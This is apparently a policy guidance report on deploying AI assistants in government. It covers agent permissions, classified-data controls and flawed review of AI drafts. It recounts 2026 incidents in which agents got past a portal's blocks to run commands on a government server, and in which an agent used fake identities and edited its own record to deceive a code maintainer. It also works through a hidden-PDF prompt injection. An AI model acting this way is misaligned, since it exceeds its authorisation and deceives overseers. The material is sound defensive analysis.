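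### Agents that exceeded their authorisation in 2026

An agent can also overstep without an attacker. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent ran without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

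The Prime Minister of Australia said in New York that the Medicare web portal had repeatedly blocked OpenAI's agent before the agent found a way round (*Press conference*, 2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay in finding and reporting the breach was more worrying. OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the next day. The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the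 official investigation would examine why.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review without publishing the full report, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans to penalise AI companies that don't quickly report incidents like the Medicare breach. OpenAI's strategy chief told a parliamentary committee that an alarm now sounds when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said this had let the company notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

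The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more alarming incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise in which agents built on seven models tried to solve challenges in simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs, accounted for 17 of these actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

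In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of their test environment. AISI had also disabled the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI says that these conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. In some runs, a mistake in the task description implied that there was no solution within the permitted scope, but agents also went outside the scope in other runs with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July,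 when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

None of these agents was a policy adviser. A department's assistant normally runs a public model with its safeguards on, and one that only searches named collections can't reach outside websites. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often such an assistant would misbehave, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The runs also don't show that a written prohibition would have failed, because AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or act on the live internet.

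The Medicare case is closer to policy work because the task was ordinary research of the kind an official might request. An agent with open internet access and a question about public spending ended up running commands on a government server. A department can't assume that an agent will only read, even if its task is just to find something out. AISI draws a similar lesson for its own tests, and will now require a positive reason for internet access, limit connections more finely, and monitor agents as they run.

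### Controls in order of strength

Removing an ability from the system is generally a stronger control than monitoring how the system uses it. Most departments will need both kinds of control.

A model with no tools can only return text to the person who asked. It can't search, save, send or publish anything. The official can still act on bad text, and data can still leak if the chat window automatically loads images from web addresses in the answer, because loading an image contacts an outside server. Removing all tools also makes the model much less useful for policy work, because the official has to find and paste in every document, and the answer can't draw on documents she didn't think to look for.

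Read-only tools restore most of that usefulness. The system can search and open documents but can't change, send or publish them, so officials still file and forward drafts by hand. That extra work is minor for an advisory system. The system might still read documents it shouldn't, which has to be prevented by limiting its document access. Using the internet can also leak information, because a search query or web address can contain words from a confidential draft. And a tool is read-only only if the computer it connects to rejects changes, since the Medicare agent's research task ended with a new file on someone else's server.

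Once a system can write files or make outside connections, it needs a list of allowed tools and destinations. The program refuses anything not on the list, so a system that may save to one folder can't save to another. The list doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted destination. For example, a department might reasonably allow GitHub, the site where developers share code, but the AISI agent submitted its malicious code there. Someone has to maintain the list, and officials have to wait when they need a new source. A list of forbidden destinations is more convenient but weaker, because nobody can foresee every destination that should be on it.

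An assistant that works through an official's own login can do whatever she can. If the department gives it a separate account with limited permissions, the mail server and document store can refuse a request even when the assistant's program has a fault. Logs will also show which actions were the system's and which were hers. A separate account doesn't prevent misuse of its permissions, or stop a well-meaning administrator from adding more. It also doesn't protect against a flaw like the one in the Medicare portal, which could be exploited without an account. The assistant will also miss some documents that the official can open, and she may not realise that its answer left them out.

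An isolated environment is a computer, often a simulated one, that can use only the connections the department has opened. It matters most for agents that run code or browse websites, because it keeps them away from the department's other systems and most of the internet. Isolation can fail because of a technical flaw. OpenAI reports that in the July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. Isolation can also work as designed but offer little protection, as at AISI, where the internet connection was open on purpose. It also makes daily use less convenient, because someone has to bring in any outside material the agent needs.

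An approval gate is a point at which software blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. It suits actions that are useful but too risky to automate, such as sending a document to another department. It stops harmful actions only if the approver notices them, and every request takes up the approver's time.

Rate limits, logs and a shut-off mostly limit damage after something has gone wrong. A cap on messages would stop an agent from writing to a thousand companies, but one email to the network company is enough to reveal what the minister is considering. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. He singles out failed calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

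Logs can limit the damage only if somebody reads them promptly. A shut-off should cancel the account's login and close its connections, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. These measures make the system little less useful to officials unless a false alarm interrupts an urgent briefing. The logs will also contain many sensitive drafts, which the department has to protect.

### A ministerial briefing assistant

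Suppose the energy department wants to turn the grid team's system into an assistant that prepares briefings for ministers. Besides searching and drafting, the assistant would save files and update the case system, the database that tracks each submission. Officials start to carry out a decision when the submission's status changes to "minister agreed", so an assistant that could edit the status could trigger that work without sending a message.

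The department first amends the scope statement to cover the new tools, then sets these permissions:

| Action | What the assistant may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search three named collections, one of which holds the consultation responses | The search service accepts no other collection, and the network blocks the internet |
| Read | Open documents in those collections | The assistant's own account has read-only rights there |
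| Draft | Write text in the chat window | No technical limit on content; a person has to check it |
| Save | Create new files in one drafts folder, without overwriting or deleting | Folder permissions |
| Send | Nothing | The program has no mail function, and the account has no mailbox |
| Publish | Nothing | The account has no rights on the department's website |
| Update the case system | Propose one change, from "drafting" to "ready for review" | The program rejects every other value, and the paper's owner approves each change |

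The assistant cannot search its drafts folder, because it might find and follow a harmful instruction that it had copied into a draft the week before. Something similar happened in one of the AISI runs, where an agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

Suppose one of the 4,000 consultation responses is a PDF with text that a human reader can't see. The hidden text is an instruction for any AI system to email the draft options to an outside address and mark the submission as agreed.

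1. Software extracts the text of the PDF, including the hidden part, and adds it to the collection. A filter might catch it, but the sender has chosen unusual wording and it gets through.
2. An official asks for a summary of what developers think. The search returns the passage, and the hidden instruction enters the model's input. The system prompt says to treat responses only as evidence. This lowers the chance that the model will follow the instruction, but on this occasion it does.
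3. The model writes a request to send an email. The program has no mail function, so it rejects the request and logs the failure. If a developer had left the function in by mistake, the mail server would still refuse, because the account has no mailbox.
4. The model writes a request to open a web address with part of the draft inside it. The network blocks the connection.
5. The model asks to save the options in a folder that outside consultants can read. The folder isn't on the list of allowed destinations, and the account has no right to write there.
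6. The model asks to change the submission's status to "minister agreed". The program accepts only "ready for review" and rejects the request. The model then asks for that status instead, and the request goes to the paper's owner. She knows that the paper isn't finished and refuses.
7. The run of failed requests triggers an alert. Security staff suspend the account, trace the requests to the PDF and remove it from the collection.

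The permissions stopped every action, but they didn't protect the summary. The hidden text could also have included an instruction to describe the sender's proposal as popular, and no control in the table would have stopped that, because drafting is allowed. Someone has to catch it by checking the summary against the responses.

A more cautious department could divide the work between two models. The first has no tools, and it reads each response and returns only a subject label from a fixed list. The second has the tools and receives the labels, but never sees the responses. David C points to research published in 2025 by teams at Google and ETH Zurich as early work on designing systems to resist injection. The division protects the department only if the program rejects any answer that isn't on the list. If the first model could also pass on quotations, a quotation could carry the hidden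 instruction to the second. The grid team wants quotations for its submission, so an ordinary program could copy them into an appendix without sending them through the second model.

### How approval gates fail

The briefing assistant has only one approval gate, so the owner has to give approval only once or twice for each paper. A cautious department might also require approval for every search and every saved file. If the assistant then made 40 requests a day and one in a thousand was harmful (both figures are invented), the owner would see a harmful request about once every five working weeks, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. By then, she probably wouldn't be reading each request carefully.

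The person who approves the system's actions needs to receive fewer requests. Harmless actions can go through without approval, forbidden ones should be impossible, and only those that are both useful and risky need to reach her. The department should also remove any button that lets her approve all future requests of the same kind, because one click would end her review of those requests for as long as the setting lasted.

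Even a rare approval request can mislead the owner if the screen doesn't show what will happen. "Allow the assistant to update the record?" doesn't specify which record, what will change or who will act on the change. For the grid paper, the screen should show the title, the old and new status, and the people the case system will notify. If a gate controls a message or a file transfer, the screen should also show the destination and the full content.

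The program should take these details from the tool call itself, not from the model's description of it. A hidden instruction can influence that description, so an official might approve "share meeting notes" when the attached file contains the draft options. The approval should apply only to the exact content she saw, so the program should ask again if the model changes the text.

Among the 2026 cases, AISI's incident comes closest to testing an approval gate under pressure. The open-source project required a human to approve changes, and the agent tried to get past that person with fake supporters and an altered account of its own activity. The person refused, which shows that a human gate can work against deliberate deception. But this is only one refusal, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Approvers should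 therefore have a record of the system's actions that the system can't edit, and should check directly with any colleague who is said to support a change.

The maintainer was judging a code change to a project they looked after. An official who has to approve a request while the minister's office waits for the paper may know less about what the software will do and have less time to find out. For an action that would commit the minister, such as publishing a decision, the department has little reason to let the system act even with an official's approval, because the official can publish the decision herself in about the time it would take to check the request properly.

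## Keeping the system away from classified and restricted information

The briefing assistant in the grid case can't send, publish or overwrite anything, but it can still read its collections. If one of them contains a paper the official has no right to see, the assistant can include the contents in its answer to her without taking any forbidden action.

### Levels, clearance and need-to-know

A document's classification level is its official grade of sensitivity, which determines where a department may hold it and who may read it. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets out the British levels, and the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the American ones.

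| Level | Harm that disclosure could cause | Check on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| UK OFFICIAL | Usually little or none, at most moderate | Standard pre-employment check |
| UK SECRET | A threat to life, or serious damage to security, foreign relations or finances | Security Check for regular access |
| UK TOP SECRET | Loss of life or exceptionally grave damage | Developed Vetting for regular access |
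| US Confidential | Damage to national security | Agency's decision that the person is eligible |
| US Secret | Serious damage to national security | The same |
| US Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to national security | The same |

The lowest British level, OFFICIAL, is broader than the lowest American one, Confidential. OFFICIAL covers most of what the British public sector produces, whereas American officials may classify a paper as Confidential only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that its disclosure could cause. Much OFFICIAL material would be unclassified in the United States, though it might still be restricted for other reasons.

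Clearance is a judgement that a person can be trusted with material up to some level, but it doesn't entitle her to read everything at that level. Under the American order, she must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. The British policy limits access to people who have both the right clearance and a business need. So an official cleared to TOP SECRET who works on wind farms has no right to read about submarine patrols.

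Other markings restrict access further. RECIPIENTS ONLY limits a document to named individuals, and UK EYES ONLY excludes foreign nationals, whatever clearance they hold.

These rules also apply to software. The Cabinet Office defines a compromise to include exposing classified material to a system that lacks the necessary authorisation. An official who pastes a SECRET paper into an assistant approved only for OFFICIAL has therefore caused a breach, even if nobody reads the answer. The official must report it to the security team immediately.

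A model can't sign a non-disclosure agreement or have a need to know. It should receive a document only if the installation is approved for the document's level, the assistant's account covers the collection, and the official asking the question could open the document herself. The last condition is easy to miss. A separate account with limited permissions protects the rest of the department's files, but the assistant can still open the same files whoever is using it, including some that the user may not be allowed to open.

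### Separating the levels

The strongest barrier is to run a separate installation at each classification level, with its own model, index, accounts and logs. The Cabinet Office requires SECRET and TOP SECRET material to stay on secure networks with dedicated physical infrastructure. If the OFFICIAL assistant has no connection to those networks, neither a badly worded question nor an administrator's mistake can make it fetch a SECRET paper. The drawbacks are duplicate hardware and slower updates.

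Officials on the SECRET network still need OFFICIAL documents, and sometimes have to send something back. A cross-domain solution is equipment that moves data between networks of different classification levels under fixed rules. Moving data to the higher network is easier, because a one-way device can bring in regulators' reports or a new version of the model without letting anything out. The receiving side still has to check what arrives, since a consultation response can contain a prompt injection.

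Moving data to a network with a lower classification is riskier. A single phrase in a summary written on the SECRET network may give away a secret, and a formatted file may hold earlier drafts or comments that the reader can't see. A sensible procedure is to convert the summary to plain text and have an authorised person read all of it before release. An official also can't ask the model to "take out the secret parts" and then lower the marking herself, because under the British policy only the information's creator in the originating organisation can change its classification.

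The American rules give designers more freedom. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for setting requirements for cross-domain solutions, through a committee on national security systems. The memorandum provides for separating classification levels either between systems or on the same system, so one machine might hold two levels if the approved technology keeps them apart. This would save money, but the separation would depend on software working correctly.

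If a department trained a model further on its SECRET papers, the model might reproduce parts of them for any user, and access checks could not remove a single paper for a particular reader. The department would therefore have to treat the model itself as SECRET. Retrieval keeps the papers outside the model, where ordinary software can check permissions for each question and withdraw a document later. This is a strong reason to prefer retrieval for advisory work on restricted papers.

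### Labels, uploads and suppliers

Within a classification level, software needs a label that it can read. The Cabinet Office says that handling instructions such as RECIPIENTS ONLY add no technical protection. A careful colleague will follow them, but a search tool will index the paper like any other until someone links the marking to an access rule. Markings are also missing often enough to matter. Local policy can let staff leave ordinary OFFICIAL material unmarked, so the software can't assume that an unlabelled file is harmless.

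A file can lose its label when software prepares it for the model. DSIT's *Redbox*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's April 2025 record for its version of the tool, says that Redbox converts files to plain text and may lose headings, tables and footnotes. This kind of conversion could also remove a marking in a page header. The indexing software should therefore read the label first and attach it to every passage it cuts from the document. This is easier with American documents, because the executive order requires a classified document to show which portions are classified and at what level.

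Departments can also install software on officials' computers that blocks unapproved AI sites and prevents uploads of files labelled as restricted, but it can't monitor what officials do on their personal phones.

The department needs to know where a supplier keeps the text it receives and for how long, who can read it, and whether the supplier uses it for training. The contract needs separate clauses for retention and training because a supplier can delete a stored file but can't easily remove the same text from a model that has learned from it.

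The two published British versions of Redbox retain data differently. DSIT's version stores data in the UK for 30 days and gives nobody access to it, including administrators. The Department for Business and Trade's version keeps every interaction, which exposes a larger number of sensitive drafts but lets an auditor find out what an official asked and what Redbox answered. A department that needs audits will have to keep some record, and should protect it at least as strongly as the most sensitive material in it requires.

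MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes US rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers may enter non-public information only into approved AI tools on the Pentagon's own information systems. Suppliers of approved services must guarantee that they won't share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside the Pentagon, and must let designated authorities audit use. The rules cover software development, but a policy department could adopt the same terms in its contracts. It would still need a technical barrier to keep the data from the supplier, because a guarantee only gives the department a remedy if the supplier breaks it.

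### A search of 10,000 documents

Suppose the grid assistant's three collections hold 10,000 documents, and the official using it is allowed to open 7,000 of them. The other 3,000 include legal advice, Treasury papers and the connection dates of named companies. She asks what the government has considered paying developers whose projects are delayed. The search tool is set to pass the ten best matches to the model.

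If the tool filters after the search, it ranks all 10,000 documents, takes the top ten and then discards any she may not open. If restricted documents were spread evenly, it would discard three on average. She could open all ten in only about 3 per cent of searches (0.7 multiplied by itself ten times), so nearly every search would retrieve at least one restricted document and rely on the filter to remove it.

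However, restricted papers cluster around subjects such as compensation. Suppose eight of the top ten search results are restricted. The model then writes its answer from the other two, although another 30 useful documents that the user is allowed to read rank just below the cut-off. No restricted information leaks, but the user gets a thin answer and may not realise why.

If the tool filters first, it searches only her 7,000 documents and returns the ten best matches. The model gets a full set of sources, and no restricted text enters the results, where a later fault might expose it.

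Filtering afterwards can also reveal that restricted papers exist. An official who sees a message such as "8 results hidden" learns that the department holds sensitive material on compensation. She could then search for companies by name, one at a time, and work out from the changing number which of them has a confidential file.

The worst arrangement is to apply the filter after the model has written its answer. The software removes links to the eight restricted papers from the list of sources, but the answer still contains information from them, so removing the links only hides where the leak came from.

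Filtering before the search can also go wrong, because the index usually keeps a copy of everyone's permissions to work quickly, and the copy can be out of date. If the official leaves a project at noon and the index updates at midnight, she keeps her old access for twelve hours. To fix this, the system can filter before the search and then check the ten results against the live permissions just before the model receives them, which takes ten checks instead of 10,000.

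Both checks have to use the identity from the official's login. If the tool accepts an identity typed into the conversation, anyone can claim to be the deputy director. An administrator can test the arrangement by adding a document containing an invented word to the restricted 3,000, then asking about that word from the official's account. Nothing from the document should appear in the answer, the sources or the recorded input to the model, and the result count should not include it. The test takes little enough effort to repeat after every update.

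### Ways around the filter

A filter that checks documents can miss restricted information in the new text the system creates from them. Many tools write summaries in advance to save time. Suppose the software writes a summary of a whole collection overnight, including its restricted documents, and saves it as a new file with no restrictions. An official who can't open a Treasury paper on compensation could then read its main figure in the summary. The filter would allow this because the summary isn't on the list of 3,000 restricted documents.

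A summary should inherit every restriction on its sources. It should take the highest classification level among them, and only people entitled to read all of them should be allowed to read it. If 40 people may open one paper and 30 may open another, but only 12 may open both, only those 12 may read a summary of the two. The American order already sets similar rules for people who summarise classified documents. They must carry forward the relevant markings, identify themselves by name and position, and list the sources when there are several.

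Stored answers cause the same problem more quickly. Some systems save an answer and reuse it when another person asks a similar question. The deputy director, who is allowed to read all 10,000 documents, asks about compensation in the morning. When the official asks in the afternoon, the system returns the deputy director's answer without running a new search, so it never applies the filter. The simplest fix is to keep each person's stored answers separate. A department that wants to share them has to check that each new reader is allowed to see every source behind the answer.

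Conversation history can also expose restricted information. DSIT's Redbox keeps a history of each session so that later replies can take account of earlier ones. This causes little trouble while only one person uses the conversation and her permissions stay the same. If she shares it with a colleague, he may see passages that he couldn't have retrieved himself. If she loses access to a project and reopens an old conversation, restricted passages from that project may go back into the model's input. Whenever someone shares or reopens a conversation, the software should recheck permissions for its sources and withhold anything the reader isn't allowed to see.

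### Harmless documents in combination

Even a filter that judges every document correctly can miss what the documents reveal together, because it checks them one at a time. Suppose the official is allowed to read a list of large sites waiting for more electricity, a maintenance timetable for substations, and a planning file for a new government building. None is especially sensitive by itself, but together they might show that a military communications site depends on a single substation, and in which week it will have no backup.

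The American classification order allows an authority to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that meets the test for classification and that the items don't reveal separately. Under the British policy, aggregated sets of OFFICIAL information may warrant extra controls.

When people combine documents themselves, they need time and some idea of what to look for. An assistant can compare dozens in answer to a vague question, and the official may not notice that the result is more sensitive than its sources. Nobody can assess every combination in advance, because a collection of 7,000 documents contains about 24.5 million pairs and many more groups of three.

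A department can reduce the risk by deciding which kinds of information the assistant should not combine. It might keep substation data out of any index that also holds site plans, or require a security adviser to check answers that link named sites to weaknesses in the network. It could also treat a whole collection as SECRET, but most of the team would then be unable to use the assistant for papers that are individually harmless. The assistant is useful largely because it connects documents, so these limits reduce its usefulness more than ordinary access checks do. The department should apply them only where it can describe the harm they would prevent.

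Officials also need somewhere to send an AI answer that they think may need to be classified. Under the American order, someone who produces information that seems to need classification, but who has no authority to classify it, protects it as if it were classified. She promptly sends it to the agency with the relevant authority, which has 30 days to decide. For an AI answer, she should also keep the question and the list of sources, because a colleague could otherwise produce the same answer the next day.

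### Reported leaks and unapproved tools

Two incidents reported in early 2026 point to failures in different barriers, though both accounts need confirmation. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, had uploaded sensitive, though not necessarily classified, files to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. If the account is right, the upload controls failed to stop him, either because they had a gap or because someone had made an exception. A file is just as exposed when a senior official uploads it, so an exception for a senior official needs the same limits on data as everyone else's access.

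The other report concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a user's emails and documents. A fault reportedly led it to summarise emails that people had labelled confidential. Training staff to label documents properly would not have helped, because the software failed to act on labels that were already there. The department would need to test whether each product acts on the labels, and test again when the supplier changes the product.

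Some officials and technologists object that strict bans make leaks more likely. An official with a deadline and no approved assistant may open a public one on her phone, where the department has no contract with the provider, no log and no way to block an upload. The usual reply is that a tool approved for the right classification level removes most of the temptation to use a public one.

DSIT's record follows this reasoning. The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and before Redbox its officials had no language model they could use for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work. Redbox gave them an approved way to use several companies' models through one central account with each provider, replacing an unknown number of small accounts. By February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10, and was gaining about 150 a week.

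Those figures show that officials wanted an approved tool, but not how many had used public tools under the ban or how many stopped afterwards. No 10 was among the first users of Redbox, yet a newspaper later photographed a Downing Street aide using ChatGPT to work on a speech. One photograph can't establish how common this is, but it shows that staff in an office with an approved tool may still use outside ones.

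A department could get better evidence by counting visits to public AI sites from its network before and after it introduces an approved tool. The count would miss personal phones, so the department should also run an anonymous survey that asks what people used and why. If officials say the approved tool is slow or much weaker than the public ones, a stricter reminder probably won't change much.

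The reply seems sound for ordinary policy work, though the evidence is thin, because a department can fairly easily offer an assistant at OFFICIAL. It is weaker at SECRET, where installing an assistant safely may take years. In the meantime, some officials will be tempted to remove the names from a secret paper and use the OFFICIAL tool, even though the paper is still classified without them. Until a tool is approved for SECRET, those officials have to work without one, and managers should allow them the extra time.

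Departments can also give more precise guidance than a general ban. Estonia's justice and digital ministry has sorted widely used AI applications into coloured lists, according to the business newspaper Äripäev. The ministry tells institutions, companies and individuals not to use applications on the red list at all, and these include DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico. Bürokratt, the state's own chatbot network, is on the yellow list, so a government-run tool doesn't automatically get full approval.

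### Models on classified networks

Some governments want language models on their classified networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs American national security agencies to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models without delay. It also orders exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several separately secured parts of the government's networks (enclaves).

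The deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has said that the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). They would help analysts draft and edit judgements and pick out trends for humans to review, but would not do the thinking for them. This is close to drafting a policy submission from intelligence reports.

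On a classified network, the model is allowed to use classified information. The barrier around the network still keeps outsiders out, but everyone inside has clearance, so clearance does little to determine who may see which answer. The access checks in retrieval must therefore enforce need-to-know. A mistake in those checks would also be more serious than on an unclassified network, because the index holds the reports that the classified network exists to protect.

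On a closed network, the supplier can't routinely read prompts or update the model remotely. This protects the agency's data, but the agency has to watch for misuse and faults itself and bring in each update by controlled transfer, which makes updates slower. NSPM-11 acknowledges a gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, and orders agencies to revise their procurement to close it. It also requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

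Software can mark an answer by copying the highest classification level and the latest declassification date from the retrieved reports and listing those reports as sources. But it can't reliably identify which reports shaped the answer. If it retrieves ten reports and counts them all, an answer based on nine unclassified ones may be marked Top Secret because of a tenth that contributed nothing. Too many such markings would keep useful analysis from people who need it. The official who adopts the text should therefore check the proposed marking against the sources, since the American order already requires a named person to be responsible for the marking.

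### The American rules in force

The rules for classified systems changed considerably in 2026.

| Document | What it covers | What was due to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Who may classify and read information | Agency rules, already in place |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | AI in national security agencies | A policy on governing its use and a classified annex, both by 3 September 2026 |
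| NSPM-12, 12 June 2026 | Cyber security of national security systems | New standards for reporting incidents, then updated agency policies |

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked certain Biden administration restrictions. An agency now needs to check controls it wrote under the earlier memorandum against the new one before relying on them. The governance policy should follow OMB's M-25-21, which covers ordinary federal systems, as far as is appropriate. Anyone setting up a classified assistant needs to find out whether that policy has come out and how much of M-25-21 it adopts.

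The memorandum makes agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls this lip service. The criticism is hard to judge from outside because some of the detail is in a classified annex. The public text requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but does not cover how an assistant should check a user's need to know. An agency has to build those checks on the older executive order, which requires agency computer systems to prevent access by unauthorised people.

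NSPM-12 makes the heads of civilian agencies accountable for classified material on their own systems, so the duty doesn't fall only on the military and the intelligence services. If all the bodies involved met their deadlines, agencies would update their incident policies by early December 2026. Those policies should specify whether an answer shown to a cleared colleague who has no need to know counts as an incident. Otherwise staff may treat it as a harmless software fault because nothing left the network.

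MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that President Trump has directed the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. A search for the old term alone could miss newer rules that apply.

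## How officials' review of AI drafts fails

Technical controls can stop an assistant from sending a draft or opening a restricted paper, but the owner and the reviewer have to judge whether the draft is any good. The reviewer is a second official who checks the paper and how the team used AI in it. Review is meaningful only when the person doing it has the expertise, time, information and authority to change or reject the draft, and uses them. Rubber-stamping is formal approval without meaningful review.

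The official reviewing the grid submission could miss problems or run out of time to check for them. The draft might cite a regulator's report that doesn't exist, and nobody looks it up. It might leave out the option of steering wind farms to regions with spare capacity, and she doesn't notice because she checks only what is on the page. It might attribute the queue to speculative developers, and she reads that paragraph less critically because she has believed this for years. Or she might doubt the whole draft but have only 40 minutes before the paper is due in the private office. The evidence is best for invented sources, because anyone can check whether a report exists.

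### Invented sources

In 2025, readers outside government found references to non-existent works in three official reports.

| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of the system that penalises Australian welfare claimants, for which the employment department paid about A$440,000 | References to academic works that don't exist; an invented quotation from a court judgment | Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney | A corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o; Deloitte agreed to repay its final instalment; the recommendations stayed the same |
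| The US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health | At least seven studies that don't appear to exist | Reporters at the news site NOTUS | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year education plan | At least 15 references to works that don't exist, one of them a film | Local academics and the broadcaster CBC | The education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors and promised corrections |

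Of the three reports, only Deloitte's corrected one disclosed the use of a language model. The Washington Post found web addresses in the American report containing a marker associated with OpenAI's software, which is good evidence that someone used AI in drafting it. The film in the Canadian report matches a made-up example in a university's referencing guide. In 2026, the press also reported invented sources in South Africa's draft national AI policy, but this has yet to be confirmed.

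All three reports were approved and published before anyone raised the problem, and the people who raised it had no part in approving them. Deloitte had credited a law professor with a book she never wrote, and Rudge, who knew her work, immediately thought the title sounded wrong. The NOTUS reporters looked up the studies and contacted some of the supposed authors.

Checking all 522 footnotes in the American report would take one person more than 43 hours, assuming five minutes to open each source and find the relevant passage. An official with a submission due that afternoon will check a few, probably the ones that look odd. Invented references often don't look odd, because a language model builds them from plausible names, journals and titles.

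Nobody can tell from these cases how often reviewers miss false sources. All three reports were public, so people who could recognise the false sources were able to read them. A submission to a minister is normally confidential, so an invented source in it may never be noticed. Invented sources are also the easiest kind of error to prove. If a draft cites a real report for a finding the report doesn't contain, the reviewer has to read the report to discover the error.

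Smaller false details can be just as plausible. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law and asked each model to write the official explanation for each change. They ran each case five times per model and used a language model to score the 450 resulting texts from 1 to 5 against the real explanations. The three best models averaged above 4.6 for overall closeness. They did well on standard bills, such as those that put an EU directive into national law, but gave plausible but unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones.

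Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three, scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for matching the facts. It tended to find the right type of argument but support it with wrong dates, made-up article numbers or institutions that don't exist. A reviewer who knows the subject will recognise the argument and may read on without checking the article number.

The test was harsh because the models had to guess the reasons without the source documents that a department's retrieval system would supply. Software, rather than Romanian lawyers, also scored the answers. But the models' weakness on unusual bills is a concern for policy work, because a reviewer has few earlier papers to compare with a new kind of proposal.

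### How the question changes the answer

A draft can pass every factual check and still push the minister towards one option. The official's own prompt can contribute to this. Guidance for officials often recommends giving the model context, such as which minister a briefing is for. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, describes small-scale tests of the effects of such context.

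In one test, a model answered two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right Chancellor. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and told Merz's office that the case for caution was. It claimed medium confidence both times.

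The emails differed in the worries they stated as well as in the sender's name. Esken's office worried that large companies would entrench their power, while Merz's worried about the burden of compliance. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test therefore can't show whether the model responded to the party, the person or the stated worry. The risk for the grid team is much the same in each case, because an official who mentions that the minister dislikes regional targets may get back an "evidence-based" assessment that agrees with the minister.

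In a second test, the model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power, with only the named source changed. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The reason given in the model's output was that the foundation was unlikely to have said such a thing. AlgorithmWatch calls this coherence bias, and points out that many people would instead give more weight to an argument that had persuaded its usual opponents.

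Treating the attribution as suspect had some basis, since false attributions turn up often. But the model was asked to judge how strong the argument was, and the argument hadn't changed. If an official pastes in a lobby group's unexpected concession, the model might mark it down for being unexpected, even though it could be the most informative response in the consultation.

AlgorithmWatch also reports that similar changes made no difference in other cases, and that the model's answer sometimes included a note that the prompt asked for support for a presumption. No officials took part, so the tests are evidence only about the drafts, not about the people who review them. But a reviewer can't detect this kind of slant from the finished paper alone. She would need to see the prompt and, ideally, the answer to a differently worded one.

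Slant can also build up across teams. If officials in the energy department, the Treasury and the business department put similar questions to similar models, they may get similar lists of options. Each reviewer would see only one paper, which would look reasonable, and the minister's office could then mistake the agreement for three departments reaching the same view independently.

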